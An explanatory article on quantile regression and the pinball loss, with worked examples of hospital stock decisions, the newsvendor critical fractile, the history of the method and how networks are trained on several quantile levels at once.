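# Pinball loss, quantile regression and the use of high quantiles when misses cost more than false alarms

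## Quantiles, the pinball loss and unequal costs of error

Quantile regression estimates a quantile of an uncertain outcome, which is a value that the outcome should stay at or below with a chosen probability. Ordinary regression estimates an average. The two methods differ in their loss, the penalty that a model is trained to reduce. Quantile regression uses the pinball loss, which multiplies the size of the error by one weight when the forecast is too low and by another when it is too high. Any model that learns by reducing a loss, including a neural network, can learn quantiles this way. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, trained deep networks with this loss to forecast the unemployment rate one month ahead, and *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) uses it to express the uncertainty in tree heights estimated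 by remote sensing.

When a forecaster's errors have unequal costs, it suits them to penalize forecasts that are too high and too low at different rates. For example, a hospital planner might decide each morning how many units of a short-lived blood product to keep ready. A missing unit delays an operation, which costs far more than wasting a spare one. The number the planner chooses should probably be above the average demand, by an amount that depends on how demand varies and how unequal the costs are.

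### Mean, median and quantile

Suppose the hospital has records of ten days that looked just like today, and demand on those days was 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 18 units. The mean is 50/10 = 5. A median is a value with at least half the outcomes at or below it and at least half at or above it, so every value from 3 to 4 is a median.

Quantiles extend the median to other shares of the outcomes. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (Steinwart and Christmann, 2011) defines the τ-quantile, for a level τ (tau) between 0 and 1, as the set of values for which the probability of an outcome at or below the value is at least τ and the probability of one at or above it is at least 1 − τ. At τ = 0.85 only 10 qualifies, because nine of the ten outcomes are at or below it and two are at or above it. Any lower value has at most eight outcomes at or below it, and any higher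 value has at most one at or above it. When several values qualify, the usual convention is to take the smallest (Koenker, 2017, *Quantile regression 40 years on*). By that rule the median here is 3, and the 0.9 quantile, which could be anything from 10 to 18, is 10.

Extreme outcomes can affect the mean much more than the median or the 0.85 quantile. If demand on the worst day had been 180 units instead of 18, the mean would rise from 5 to 21.2, but the median and the 0.85 quantile would not change. A quantile depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, so it stays the same when outcomes change but remain on the same side.

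A forecaster almost always wants the conditional mean, median or quantile, which describes the outcome Y among cases with the same known inputs x. For the hospital, x might include the weekday, the season and the list of planned operations. The conditional τ-quantile is the smallest q for which P(Y ≤ q | x) ≥ τ, and it changes with x.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below a quantile forecast, and it should equal τ. In *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) call a share below the stated level under-coverage and a share above it over-coverage. For an upper quantile (τ well above 0.5), they regard over-coverage as usually tolerable and under-coverage as a failure. When outcomes are discrete, even a correct quantile can cover more than τ. For example, the 0.85 quantile of the ten days covers 0.9 of them. The mean has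 no fixed coverage. It covers 0.7 of the days in the example and would cover 0.9 with the 180-unit day.

### The pinball loss

Write y for the outcome and q for the forecast. At level τ the pinball loss is

L(y, q) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

With τ = 0.9 and an outcome of y = 10, a forecast of q = 8 is two units too low and has a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A forecast of 12 has a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Each unit of underprediction adds nine times as much loss as a unit of overprediction, so a model must forecast high to keep its average loss low. At τ = 0.2, the loss penalizes overprediction more, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.2 for underprediction. Programmers often prefer an equivalent one-line form, the larger of τ(y − q) and (τ − 1)(y − q), which Chen and Li (2025) use in *Colorful Pinball*.

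A graph of the loss against the error y − q is a V with its point at zero. The right arm, where the forecast was too low, rises by τ per unit of error, and the left arm rises by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the arms are equally steep. At τ = 0.95 the right arm is 19 times as steep as the left, and the V looks like a check mark, which is why the loss is also called check loss or tick loss. Chi and colleagues also list the names quantile loss and lin-lin loss, the latter because the function is linear on both sides. Doubling an error therefore doubles the loss, whereas it would quadruple squared error.

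### Why the minimiser is a quantile

The formula never mentions quantiles, so it takes a short argument to see why minimising it produces one. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome falls at or below q, and raise the forecast from q by a tiny amount δ. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above the forecast, the shortfall shrinks, and the loss drops by τδ. With probability F(q) the outcome lies at or below it, the excess grows, and the loss rises by (1 − τ)δ. The expected loss therefore changes by

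(1 − τ) F(q) δ − τ (1 − F(q)) δ = (F(q) − τ) δ.

The slope of the expected loss at q is F(q) − τ, where F(q) is the share of outcomes at or below q. The slope is negative when that share is less than τ, zero when it equals τ, and positive when it is greater. Since F(q) never falls as q rises, the slope never falls either, so the expected loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and any point where the slope is zero minimizes it. Koenker obtains the same condition, F(q) = τ, by differentiating the integral for the expected loss.

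With the hospital's ten days, F rises in steps and jumps from 0.8 to 0.9 at 10, so it never equals 0.85. The slope of the loss is 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05 just below 10 and 0.9 − 0.85 = +0.05 just above it, so the loss stops falling and starts rising at 10. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) gives the general rule that the slope at such a point is an interval from P(Y < q) − τ to P(Y ≤ q) − τ. The point is a minimum if the interval contains zero.

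At τ = 0.5 both weights are one half, so the pinball loss is |y − q|/2, half the absolute error. Halving a loss does not move its minimum, so the median also minimizes the expected absolute error. The slope of the expected loss is exactly zero between 3 and 4, so every forecast in that range does equally well. The expected squared error has slope 2(q − mean), so its minimum is at the mean. Each outcome contributes to that slope in proportion to its distance from the forecast, while its contribution to the slope of the expected pinball loss depends only on which side of the forecast it falls.

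The averages over the ten days show the three losses picking three different forecasts:

| Units kept ready | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean pinball loss at τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31.8 | 3.8 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 3.8 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 27.8 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 31.8 | 4.8 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 52.8 | 6.6 | 1.55 |
| 18 | 196.8 | 13.0 | 1.95 |

A planner who keeps 5 units each day has 20 spare units over the ten days and runs 20 short. With 10 units each day, the shortfall drops to 8, all on one day, but the number of spare units rises to 58. The better choice depends on how much a missing unit costs compared with a spare one. Squared and absolute error don't account for this difference because both penalize overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally.

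A good forecaster can look bad when the loss used for scoring doesn't match the quantity they forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the statistician, knew how the prices arose and always gave their true conditional mean. Another, the pessimist, forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error than the pessimist, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. The prices were so skewed that the median was less than half the mean, and a forecaster who gave the median had an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast must either disclose the loss beforehand or say which quantity to forecast, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

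### Learning from one outcome at a time

The hospital example had ten outcomes for identical inputs. In training, a network typically gets only one outcome for each set of inputs, not the distribution behind it. The pinball loss still works because its slope depends on whether the outcome lies above or below the forecast, not on the size of the error. An outcome above the forecast pushes it up with weight τ, and an outcome below pushes it down with weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, one outcome above the forecast balances nine below it, so over many similar cases the forecast settles where about nine in ten outcomes fall below it.

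The underlying result, stated by Steinwart and Christmann, is that where the conditional quantile is unique, it is essentially the only function of the inputs that minimizes the expected pinball loss. This result assumes that the loss is averaged over all possible cases and that any function can be chosen. A real network is trained on finite data and can represent only some functions, so it only gets near the minimum.

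According to Steinwart and Christmann, a pinball loss near the minimum generally guarantees rather little about how close the learned function is to the true quantile. They prove a stronger statement under mild conditions on how much probability lies close to the quantile: in the standard case, the typical distance between the learned function and the true quantile is at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss. The constant depends on how thinly the outcomes are spread. Chen and Li show why with an expansion around the true quantile. A forecast that is off by a small amount ε raises the expected loss by about ½fε², where f is the probability density of outcomes at the quantile. Far out in the upper tail f is usually small, so a sizeable error barely raises the loss. The table shows this roughly. Going from 4 units to 5 lowers the pinball loss by 0.25, while going from the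 best value, 10, to 18 raises it by only 0.40.

The pinball loss finds the τ-quantile of whatever labels it receives, so training on raw outcomes avoids a bias that arises when the labels are themselves sample quantiles. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* proves this for a network trained with the pinball loss at level τ to predict sample τ-quantiles computed from groups of observations. The network learns the τ-quantile of a noisy estimate of the τ-quantile, so its forecast is too high for τ above 0.5 and too low for τ below it. At the median, the leading error term vanishes. If the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and each label comes from 100 observations, the paper's formula puts the 0.9 forecast at about 1.50, when the true value is 1.28.

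### Where the method came from

Fitting lines by minimising absolute errors is older than least squares. Boscovich did this in the eighteenth century, and Laplace did it later, both requiring the residuals to average to zero. In 1888 Edgeworth dropped this constraint and gave a workable algorithm. By Koenker's account, the proposal then received little attention until the 1950s, when researchers recognised it as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers could solve. Gneiting cites decision theory textbooks from 1961 and 1967 for the result that a quantile minimises the asymmetric loss, and Koenker traces the idea back to Edgeworth.

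Nobody seems to have fitted regressions for quantiles other than the median before *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978). The paper extended the minimisation that yields ordinary sample quantiles to the linear model, with least absolute residuals as a special case. It also derived the large-sample distribution of the estimates, which provided the statistical inference that median regression had lacked. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) later illustrated the method with chief executives' pay, household spending on food and infant birthweight.

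The two economists had started from a counting property, which Koenker recalls in the 2017 survey. When a linear model with p coefficients, including an intercept, is fitted to n observations, N of them lie strictly below the fitted surface. Barring coincidences in the data, τ must lie between N/n and (N + p)/n. With 1,000 observations, five coefficients and τ = 0.9, between 895 and 900 observations lie strictly below the fit. This is guaranteed only for the data used in fitting.

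### Misses, false alarms and two kinds of decision

Weather services have standard terms for errors in forecasting events. EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?*, a teaching page for meteorologists, sorts yes-or-no forecasts into four boxes. A false alarm is a "yes" forecast followed by no event, and a miss is a "no" forecast followed by an event. The Developmental Testbed Center's *METplus Practical Session Guide (Version 5.0)* gives the example of a miss in which it rains on a day when no rain was forecast. The other two boxes hold the correct forecasts, which are hits, where a forecast event occurred, and cases where no event was forecast and none occurred.

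The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For forecasts of an amount, it is the cost of one unit of underprediction divided by the cost of one unit of overprediction. If a missing unit of blood costs the hospital 900 euros and a wasted one costs 100, the cost ratio is 9. The pinball loss at τ = 0.9 has the same ratio between its weights on underprediction and overprediction, 0.9 and 0.1.

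The two versions of the ratio apply to different decisions. A planner who chooses an amount can pick any number, and the loss grows with every unit of error. Someone who decides whether to warn has two options, and afterwards only whether the event happened matters. Suppose the hospital calls in extra donors whenever it expects demand above 8 units. Days with demand of 10 and of 18 are then the same for the person who decides whether to call donors, but they differ by eight units for the planner who stocks the refrigerator. A quantile forecast can serve either of them. The planner stocks the forecast amount, and the person who issues the warning checks whether the forecast exceeds 8. This check amounts to warning when the probability of the event exceeds a fixed level, as Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) explain in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*.

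## The case for training on the quantile that the costs imply

Someone who knows what each kind of error costs can train a forecaster to minimise that cost directly. Suppose each unit short costs c_u and each unit over costs c_o. If the planner provides q units and the outcome is y, the cost is

C(y, q) = c_u (y − q) if y ≥ q, and c_o (q − y) if y < q.

Like the pinball loss, this is a V with its point at zero. The two differ only in scale if some level τ and some constant k satisfy kτ = c_u and k(1 − τ) = c_o. Adding these equations gives k = c_u + c_o, and putting that back into the first gives

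τ = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

For every outcome, the cost is therefore (c_u + c_o) times the pinball loss at this level, so the amount with the lowest expected cost is the τ-quantile. If r = c_u/c_o is the cost ratio, the level is r/(r + 1). A ratio of 1 gives 0.5 (the median), 4 gives 0.8, 9 gives 0.9 and 19 gives 0.95.

The hospital's costs are 900 and 100 euros, so k is 1,000 euros and τ is 0.9. Over the ten recorded days, keeping 5 units costs an average of 2,000 euros a day and keeping 10 costs 1,300. The average pinball losses at τ = 0.9 are 2.0 and 1.3.

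The equality holds for each outcome separately, so the loss on every training example is the cost of that day's decision in thousands of euros. This is the main reason to train at the implied level from the start. A network has limited data and parameters, so a change that improves the forecast for some inputs often worsens it for others. Training on squared error favours any change that lowers the average squared error, even one that would lose the hospital money. With the pinball loss at τ = 0.9, this can't happen on the training data, because the loss is the cost. The planner also doesn't need to assume a shape for the distribution or do a second calculation to turn a forecast into an amount. *Goal-Oriented Probabilistic Forecasting for Dynamic PRB Allocation in 5G Networks* (Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio, 2026) uses the same identity to allocate radio capacity for these reasons.

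The quantile level stays fixed as long as the costs do, but the predicted quantile changes with the inputs. Two days can have the same median demand for blood but very different spreads, for instance because one has several operations that seldom need blood but sometimes need a lot. The 0.9 quantile is higher on that day. A planner who adds a constant margin to a median forecast would stock the same amount on both days.

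The argument depends on the shape of the costs. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) describes a class of losses, including pinball loss, for which a quantile is the best single forecast and the costs of underprediction and overprediction set its level. No loss outside the class has that property, so other costs, such as a fixed penalty for any shortage, can make a different forecast best.

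### The newsvendor problem

Stock-keepers had this rule long before anyone trained a network on it. They know it from the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing the day's demand and can't sell the leftovers tomorrow. *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) gives each unit a cost c, a selling price p and a salvage value s, which the seller gets if the unit is left over. A missed sale loses the margin, so c_u = p − c, and a leftover unit loses c_o = c − s. The best order q is the quantile of demand at level c_u/(c_u + c_o) = (p − c)/(p − s), known as the critical fractile. At that order, the expected margin on one more unit, (p − c)(1 − F(q)), equals the expected loss on it, (c − s)F(q).

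The order that minimises the expected cost of errors also maximises expected profit. A seller who knew demand in advance would order exactly y and earn (p − c)y. The actual profit is (p − c)y − C(y, q), and the order q affects only C(y, q).

Edgeworth, who also worked on median regression in the same period, seems to have been the first to publish on the problem. He read *The mathematical theory of banking* to the British Association in September 1886, and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* printed it in March 1888. According to *125 years of inventory management, 100 years of EOQ*, a history of stock control, the paper dealt with stocks of cash. The history gives the rule in modern notation as P(D ≤ S) = p/(p + h), where D is demand, S is the stock, and p and h now stand for the costs of each unit short and each unit over. It adds that the best version of each standard reordering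 policy meets the same condition, even though these policies carry leftover stock into the next period.

Later writers usually start the story in the 1950s. Kogan (2004) names two pioneering works, one by Morse and Kimball and the other by Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*. Arrow and colleagues wrote their paper in the summer of 1950 at a logistics conference of the RAND Corporation, and they had in mind public agencies and hospitals as well as firms. In their one-period model an organisation buys and stores each unit at a cost m. Delivering a unit is worth a, each unit of unmet demand brings a further penalty B, and leftover stock is worth nothing. If there are no bulk discounts and no fixed penalty for running out, their condition for the best stock S becomes

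m = (a + B)(1 − F(S)), or F(S) = (a + B − m)/(a + B).

This is the newsvendor rule again, with c_u = a + B − m and c_o = m. Arrow and colleagues never single out this rule, which is a special case of their more general equation. They graph a different case, in which the penalty is the same however large the shortage.

There is some evidence that applying the rule raises profits. Schweitzer and Cachon report that Fisher and Raman (1996) built an ordering algorithm based on the newsvendor problem for a maker of fashion clothing, and that it raised profits by about 60% over the managers' own decisions. The managers had systematically ordered less than the algorithm recommended. We can't infer from one firm how large the gain would be elsewhere, but the result shows that experienced people can order far from the best quantile.

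### An example with exponential outcomes

How much the right quantile saves depends on the cost ratio and the distribution of outcomes. The saving is easy to calculate for an exponential distribution, where small outcomes are common and large ones rare. With a mean of 1, the probability of an outcome above q is e^(−q). Each unit of overprediction costs 1 and each unit of underprediction costs r.

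The expected shortfall is the integral of e^(−y) from q to infinity, which is e^(−q). The expected excess minus the expected shortfall always equals q minus the mean, so the expected excess is e^(−q) + q − 1. Multiplying the shortfall by r and adding the excess gives

expected cost = (r + 1)e^(−q) + q − 1.

The slope of the expected cost, 1 − (r + 1)e^(−q), is zero at q = ln(r + 1). The probability of an outcome at or below that amount is 1 − 1/(r + 1) = r/(r + 1), which matches the general rule. The minimum expected cost is also ln(r + 1).

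The median of this distribution is ln 2, or 0.69, and the 0.9 quantile is ln 10, or 2.30. The table gives the expected cost of providing each amount.

| Cost ratio | Implied level | Median | Mean | 0.9 quantile | Quantile at the implied level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 4.69 | 3.68 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 9.69 | 7.36 | 3.30 | 3.00 |

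Using the 0.9 quantile instead of the median halves the cost when a missing unit costs nine times as much as a spare one, but more than doubles it when the two cost the same. If r is the ratio of the cost of a missing unit to that of a spare one, the median costs 0.5(r + 1) − 0.31 and the 0.9 quantile costs 0.1(r + 1) + 1.30. The 0.9 quantile therefore costs less only if 0.4(r + 1) exceeds 1.61, which means a ratio above about 3.0. The mean costs 0.37(r + 1), so the 0.9 quantile costs less than the mean only when the ratio exceeds about 3.9. This threshold is higher because the distribution is skewed, which puts the mean at the 0.63 quantile, the best level for a ratio of about 1.7.

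These crossovers depend on the shape of the distribution but not on the units of measurement. For normally distributed outcomes, where the mean and the median coincide, the 0.9 quantile has a lower expected loss than the median once the ratio exceeds about 2.6. In both cases, knowing only that misses are "worse" than false alarms isn't enough to prefer the 0.9 quantile, because at a ratio of 2 it has a higher expected loss than the median.

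### Where the cost ratio comes from

In *The Newsvendor Problem*, Porteus (2008) describes someone who must choose an amount before learning how much they need, and who knows the economic consequences of having too much or too little. Often people don't know those consequences well, so the quantile level they choose is only as accurate as their estimate of the ratio between the two costs.

A trader can often calculate the ratio from accounts and contracts. A supply chain handout from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the wholesale cost, the retail price and the salvage value, which might come from selling leftovers back to the wholesaler at a discount. In Seoul National University's *Betting on Uncertain Demand*, a lecture on the newsvendor model, a seller buys a seasonal product for $110, sells it for $190 and sells leftovers for $90. The seller loses $80 on each missed sale and $20 on each leftover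 unit, so the ratio is 4 and the quantile level is 0.8. If the supplier agreed to take leftovers back at $100, the ratio would double to 8 and the level would rise to 0.89, so a network trained at 0.8 would recommend orders that are too small.

Accounts also leave out costs that nobody invoices. Schweitzer and Cachon note that running out of stock can anger customers and lose market share, and they prove that any extra cost per missed sale raises the best order quantity. In the Seoul example, $80 of lost goodwill per missed sale would also double the ratio to 8. A hospital has no selling price. Arrow and colleagues write that a nonprofit body has to put a money value on its services, but that outside commerce such values can only be estimated roughly.

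Many organisations don't put a price on errors and instead decide how often they will accept one. Arrow and colleagues found this approach in earlier work on stock-keeping and observed that anyone who chooses a probability of running out is implicitly judging how much damage that would do. They calculated that, if demand is roughly normal, a stock two standard deviations above the average leaves a 2.3% chance of running out. With no fixed penalty for running out, that stock is best when the value of a unit plus the penalty for missing it is 44 times the cost of buying and storing one, a cost ratio of 43. At three standard deviations the cost ratio is 739. Cost estimates also imply a chance of running out, and Arrow and colleagues recommend using that chance to check the estimates. If it looks absurd, they are probably wrong.

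Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Safe Throughput Forecasting for Starlink Networks*, set a budget of this kind by allowing overestimates in at most 35% of cases. They forecast how much data a satellite internet link could carry over the next 15 time slots. Overestimates are the more harmful error because an operator who counts on capacity that isn't there has to drop users' sessions, so the right forecast is a quantile below the median. They trained decision-tree models with the pinball loss at levels between 0.15 and 0.40, then used held-out data to pick the level with the smallest absolute error among those that stayed within the budget.

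The chosen levels on their three datasets were 0.244, 0.306 and 0.314, and at these levels the models overestimated in about 35% of test cases. Perfect quantile forecasts would overestimate that often at a level of 0.35, so setting the level equal to the budget would probably have exceeded the budget. Xie and colleagues also tried shrinking an ordinary forecast by a constant factor until it met the same budget. The trained quantiles had a 6% lower average overestimate and a 1.5% lower absolute error than a tree-based forecast shrunk this way. This modestly supports learning the quantile over applying a uniform margin.

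The 35% was a default setting that Xie and colleagues didn't derive from costs. If costs are proportional to the error, a level of 0.35 implies that a unit of overestimation costs 1.9 times as much as a unit of underestimation, which may or may not suit a given operator. A limit on how often overestimates occur also ignores their size, so an overestimate of 1 megabit per second counts as much as one of 100. And an average rate can hide bad periods. Every method overestimated more often in the slots with the lowest throughput than it did overall. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because choosing slots with low outcomes favors overestimates even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But an overestimate is most likely to drop sessions in these slots.

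Service targets can be ambiguous too. *125 years of inventory management, 100 years of EOQ* criticizes textbooks and software for confusing the probability of not running out with the share of demand met from stock. In the hospital's ten days, a stock of 10 units avoids a shortage on 90% of days, but it takes 13 units to supply 90% of the blood surgeons asked for. Only the probability of not running out corresponds to a quantile level.

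Some modellers set the ratio by judgement. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a network that predicts how many minutes a cell, the basic unit of radio coverage, may be inactive before an alarm calls out an engineer. Without cost data, the developers chose the pinball loss at τ = 0.75, which penalises a forecast that is too low three times as heavily as one that is too high. They reasoned that a low threshold misses real faults, while a high one causes needless callouts.

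That gets the direction wrong, because the paper defines the threshold as the maximum acceptable inactive time, so raising it makes the alarm harder to trigger and misses more faults. The developers' rule halves the threshold in the evening to be stricter when more customers would notice a failure. If a missed fault costs three times as much as a false alarm, the quantile level should be 0.25. The test results couldn't expose the mistake because nobody had recorded the right thresholds. The developers generated the training and test labels with a percentile rule, and the scores measure how closely the network reproduces that rule.

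The ratio can also be inferred from past forecasts. If a forecaster has been minimising a cost of this form, the share of outcomes at or below their forecasts indicates the level, which gives the ratio. *Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions for forecast evaluations under asymmetric loss functions* (Guler, Ng and Xiao, 2017) uses a more refined version of this method, based on quantile regressions of outcomes on forecasts. It found that a PC manufacturer weighed underforecasts about four times as heavily as overforecasts, which corresponds to a level of 0.8. The US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth showed the opposite asymmetry, with overforecasts weighed about 1.5 times as heavily as underforecasts, which corresponds to a level of 0.4.

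The inference assumes that past forecasters knew their costs and responded to them correctly. If they didn't, a bias in their forecasts would look like a preference. The PC maker shared its forecasts within a supply chain, and a company that wants its suppliers to hold plenty of parts might forecast high because the suppliers pay for the surplus. A ratio of 4 would then be a poor measure of what errors cost the whole chain.

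Schweitzer and Cachon's experiments show that people can fail to choose the best quantile even when they have all the figures. In one experiment, 34 MBA students each placed 30 orders for a product that sold for 12 francs and was worthless if left over. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. When the product cost 3 francs, the best order was 225, the 0.75 quantile, and when it cost 9 francs, the best order was 75. Across the two experiments, people ordered too few of the high-profit products and too many of the low-profit ones, and feedback and training didn't correct this. Someone inferring the cost ratio from such orders would get a number too close to 1. A student who ordered 180 of the high-profit product would appear to weigh a missed sale 1.5 times as heavily as a leftover unit, when the true ratio was 3.

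A moderate error in the cost ratio may raise the expected cost only modestly. In the exponential example with a true ratio of 9, a planner who believes the ratio is 4 raises the expected cost from 2.30 to 2.61, or by 13%. One who believes it is 19 raises it to 2.50, or by 8%. Swapping the two costs is much worse. With a true ratio of 3, a planner who swaps them provides the 0.25 quantile instead of the 0.75 quantile, which raises the expected cost from 1.39 to 2.29, or by 65%.

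## The case for training one network on several quantiles

A network trained at a single quantile level suits only one cost ratio, so it no longer fits when that ratio changes. Training the network at several levels gives a forecast for each, and users can pick the one that fits their costs.

### From the input to the update

The method requires only a small change to an ordinary forecasting network. In *Beyond MSE* (2026), van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon applied it to SmaAt-UNet, a network that forecasts rain over the Netherlands from radar maps. The input is 18 maps covering the past 90 minutes, and the output covers the next hour in 12 five-minute steps. Shared layers turn the input maps into internal features. The last layer, the quantile head, turns those features into three maps per step, at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, for a total of 36 maps of 288 by 288 cells. The version trained on squared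 error has the same shared layers but outputs one map per step, for a total of 12.

Nobody ever observes a 0.9 quantile, so there are no separate training targets for the three levels. The training program compares all three forecasts for a cell with the same observed rainfall, using the pinball loss with a different τ for each. It then multiplies each loss by a weight and adds them up:

total loss = Σ w_τ L_τ(y, q_τ),

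where q_τ is the output at level τ, w_τ is the weight of that level, and the sum runs over levels, cells and time steps. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon gave the median a weight of 1 and the two upper quantiles 0.5 each.

To reduce this loss, the program uses the slope of the loss with respect to each output to move that output in the direction that lowers the loss. Before weighting, the slope is −τ when the forecast is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. When the forecast is exactly right, the loss has a corner, and the software can use any value from −τ to 1 − τ. These values are called subgradients, which generalise slopes to functions with corners.

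Suppose a network forecasts the hospital's demand as 3, 10 and 14 units at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. If demand is 7, the slopes of the loss are −0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, so the median moves up and the two upper quantiles move down a little. If demand is 18, the slopes are −0.5, −0.9 and −0.95, and all three move up. As with a single output, the pushes on each forecast balance when a share τ of outcomes lies below it. Each output has its own balance point because no term in the total loss contains two outputs.

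The levels influence each other only through the shared layers. In a simple quantile head, each output is a linear function of the features, q_τ = a_τ·h + b_τ, where h is the list of features and each level has its own a_τ and b_τ. The slope of the total loss with respect to h is the sum of w_τ g_τ a_τ over the levels, where w_τ is the level's weight and g_τ is the slope of its pinball loss, either −τ or 1 − τ. Each update to the shared layers is therefore a compromise between the levels. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that this makes the features more informative and so improves the median too.

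### One forecast for many users

The method's main attraction is that the forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's costs. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of each state's daily hospital admissions from many research teams and required 23 quantile levels for each forecast. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose networks output all 23 levels for each of the next 28 days, or 644 numbers per state. With the same forecast, a manager afraid of running out of beds might plan for the 0.95 quantile, while an agency that has to pay travelling nurses even when they aren't needed might choose a lower one.

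Forecasts for electricity grids also serve users with different needs. Van Gompel, Claessens and Develder (2024), in *Probabilistic forecasting of power system imbalance using neural network-based ensembles*, forecast the gap between electricity supply and demand in Belgium. Every minute, their system outputs nine quantiles for the current quarter-hour and each of the next two. The grid operator can use them to decide how much reserve power to call on. Companies that earn money by correcting the imbalance can use them to estimate the risk of making it worse. For comparison, Van Gompel and colleagues tested gradient-boosted trees, which needed 27 separate models, one for each combination of quarter-hour and quantile.

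Quantile outputs also don't require the forecaster to choose a family of distributions, such as the normal. This helps with rainfall, which is often exactly zero and occasionally very heavy. But assuming a distribution can still be useful when there is little information about its shape. In *SPADE-S*, Wolff, Zhu and colleagues (2025) forecast demand for products at Amazon, many of which hadn't sold a unit in a year. For those products, they set every quantile up to the median to zero and took the upper ones from an exponential distribution, because they considered a simple distribution critical for robust forecasts of such sparse demand.

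The paper's own tests only partly support the exponential assumption. On the largest dataset, the complete new model lowered the pinball loss at 0.9 for these products by 10.1% compared with the original model. A version of the original model that forecast zero for them at both 0.5 and 0.9 lowered it by 10.4%. If more than 90% of outcomes are zero, the 0.9 quantile is also zero, so a fitted curve can add little at that level.

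A quantile head is also faster than a generative model. To estimate a high quantile with a generative model, the user has to draw a large sample of possible futures, while a quantile head gives the value in one pass through the network. Wolff and colleagues rejected a gamma distribution partly because its quantiles have no simple formula, so they would have had to generate many samples in training as well as in use. However, each output of a quantile head describes only one cell or time step. Heavy rain rarely reaches the 0.9 quantile everywhere at once, so a map of 0.9 quantiles doesn't show a likely storm.

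Finally, the same network provides both a central forecast and estimates of the upper tail. Users who want a single map can take the median, and those who worry about floods can use the 0.9 or 0.95 quantile.

### Which levels to train

Models are trained on very different sets of levels. Many time-series foundation models, which are trained on many series so that they can forecast new ones without retraining, use the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. One example is the model for US economic indicators in *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026). Amazon's Chronos-2 uses 21 levels, and *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose forecaster trained at 99. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio, τ/(1 − τ), for the highest level.

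| Forecaster | Quantile levels | Number of levels | Highest cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch rainfall | 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 | 3 | 19 |
| MACROCAST | 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Belgian power imbalance | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, plus 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in the lower tail and 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 in the upper | 9 | 99 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 0.01 and 0.99 | 21 | 99 |
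| COVID-19 admissions | 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 | 23 | 99 |
| General-purpose forecaster with 99 levels | 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 | 99 | 99 |

A user whose level falls between two outputs can interpolate. For example, a cost ratio of 8 implies a level of 0.89. For the exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a straight line between the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles gives 2.23 at that level, close to the true value of 2.20. Extrapolating beyond the highest output is riskier. Extending the same line to 0.95, the level for a cost ratio of 19, gives 2.65, but the true quantile is 3.00. A model that stops at 0.9 is therefore a poor fit for a user with that cost ratio, even if all nine of its outputs are accurate.

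Adding quantile levels takes little extra computation, because only the quantile head grows, but it adds no data. Out of 1,000 training outcomes, only about ten lie above the true 0.99 quantile, and the network has to learn from those ten how the quantile varies with the inputs. This makes it hard to get 99% of outcomes to fall below the 0.99 output.

### Weighting the levels

If the network could represent any function and had unlimited data, the weights w_τ wouldn't matter, since each output could reach its own minimum. In a real network, the levels share the same limited layers, and the weights determine which errors training reduces first. This weakens the argument for training at the level the costs imply, because the training loss is the user's cost when there is one level, but a weighted total of several users' costs when there are more. A change that lowers one user's cost can then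 raise another's.

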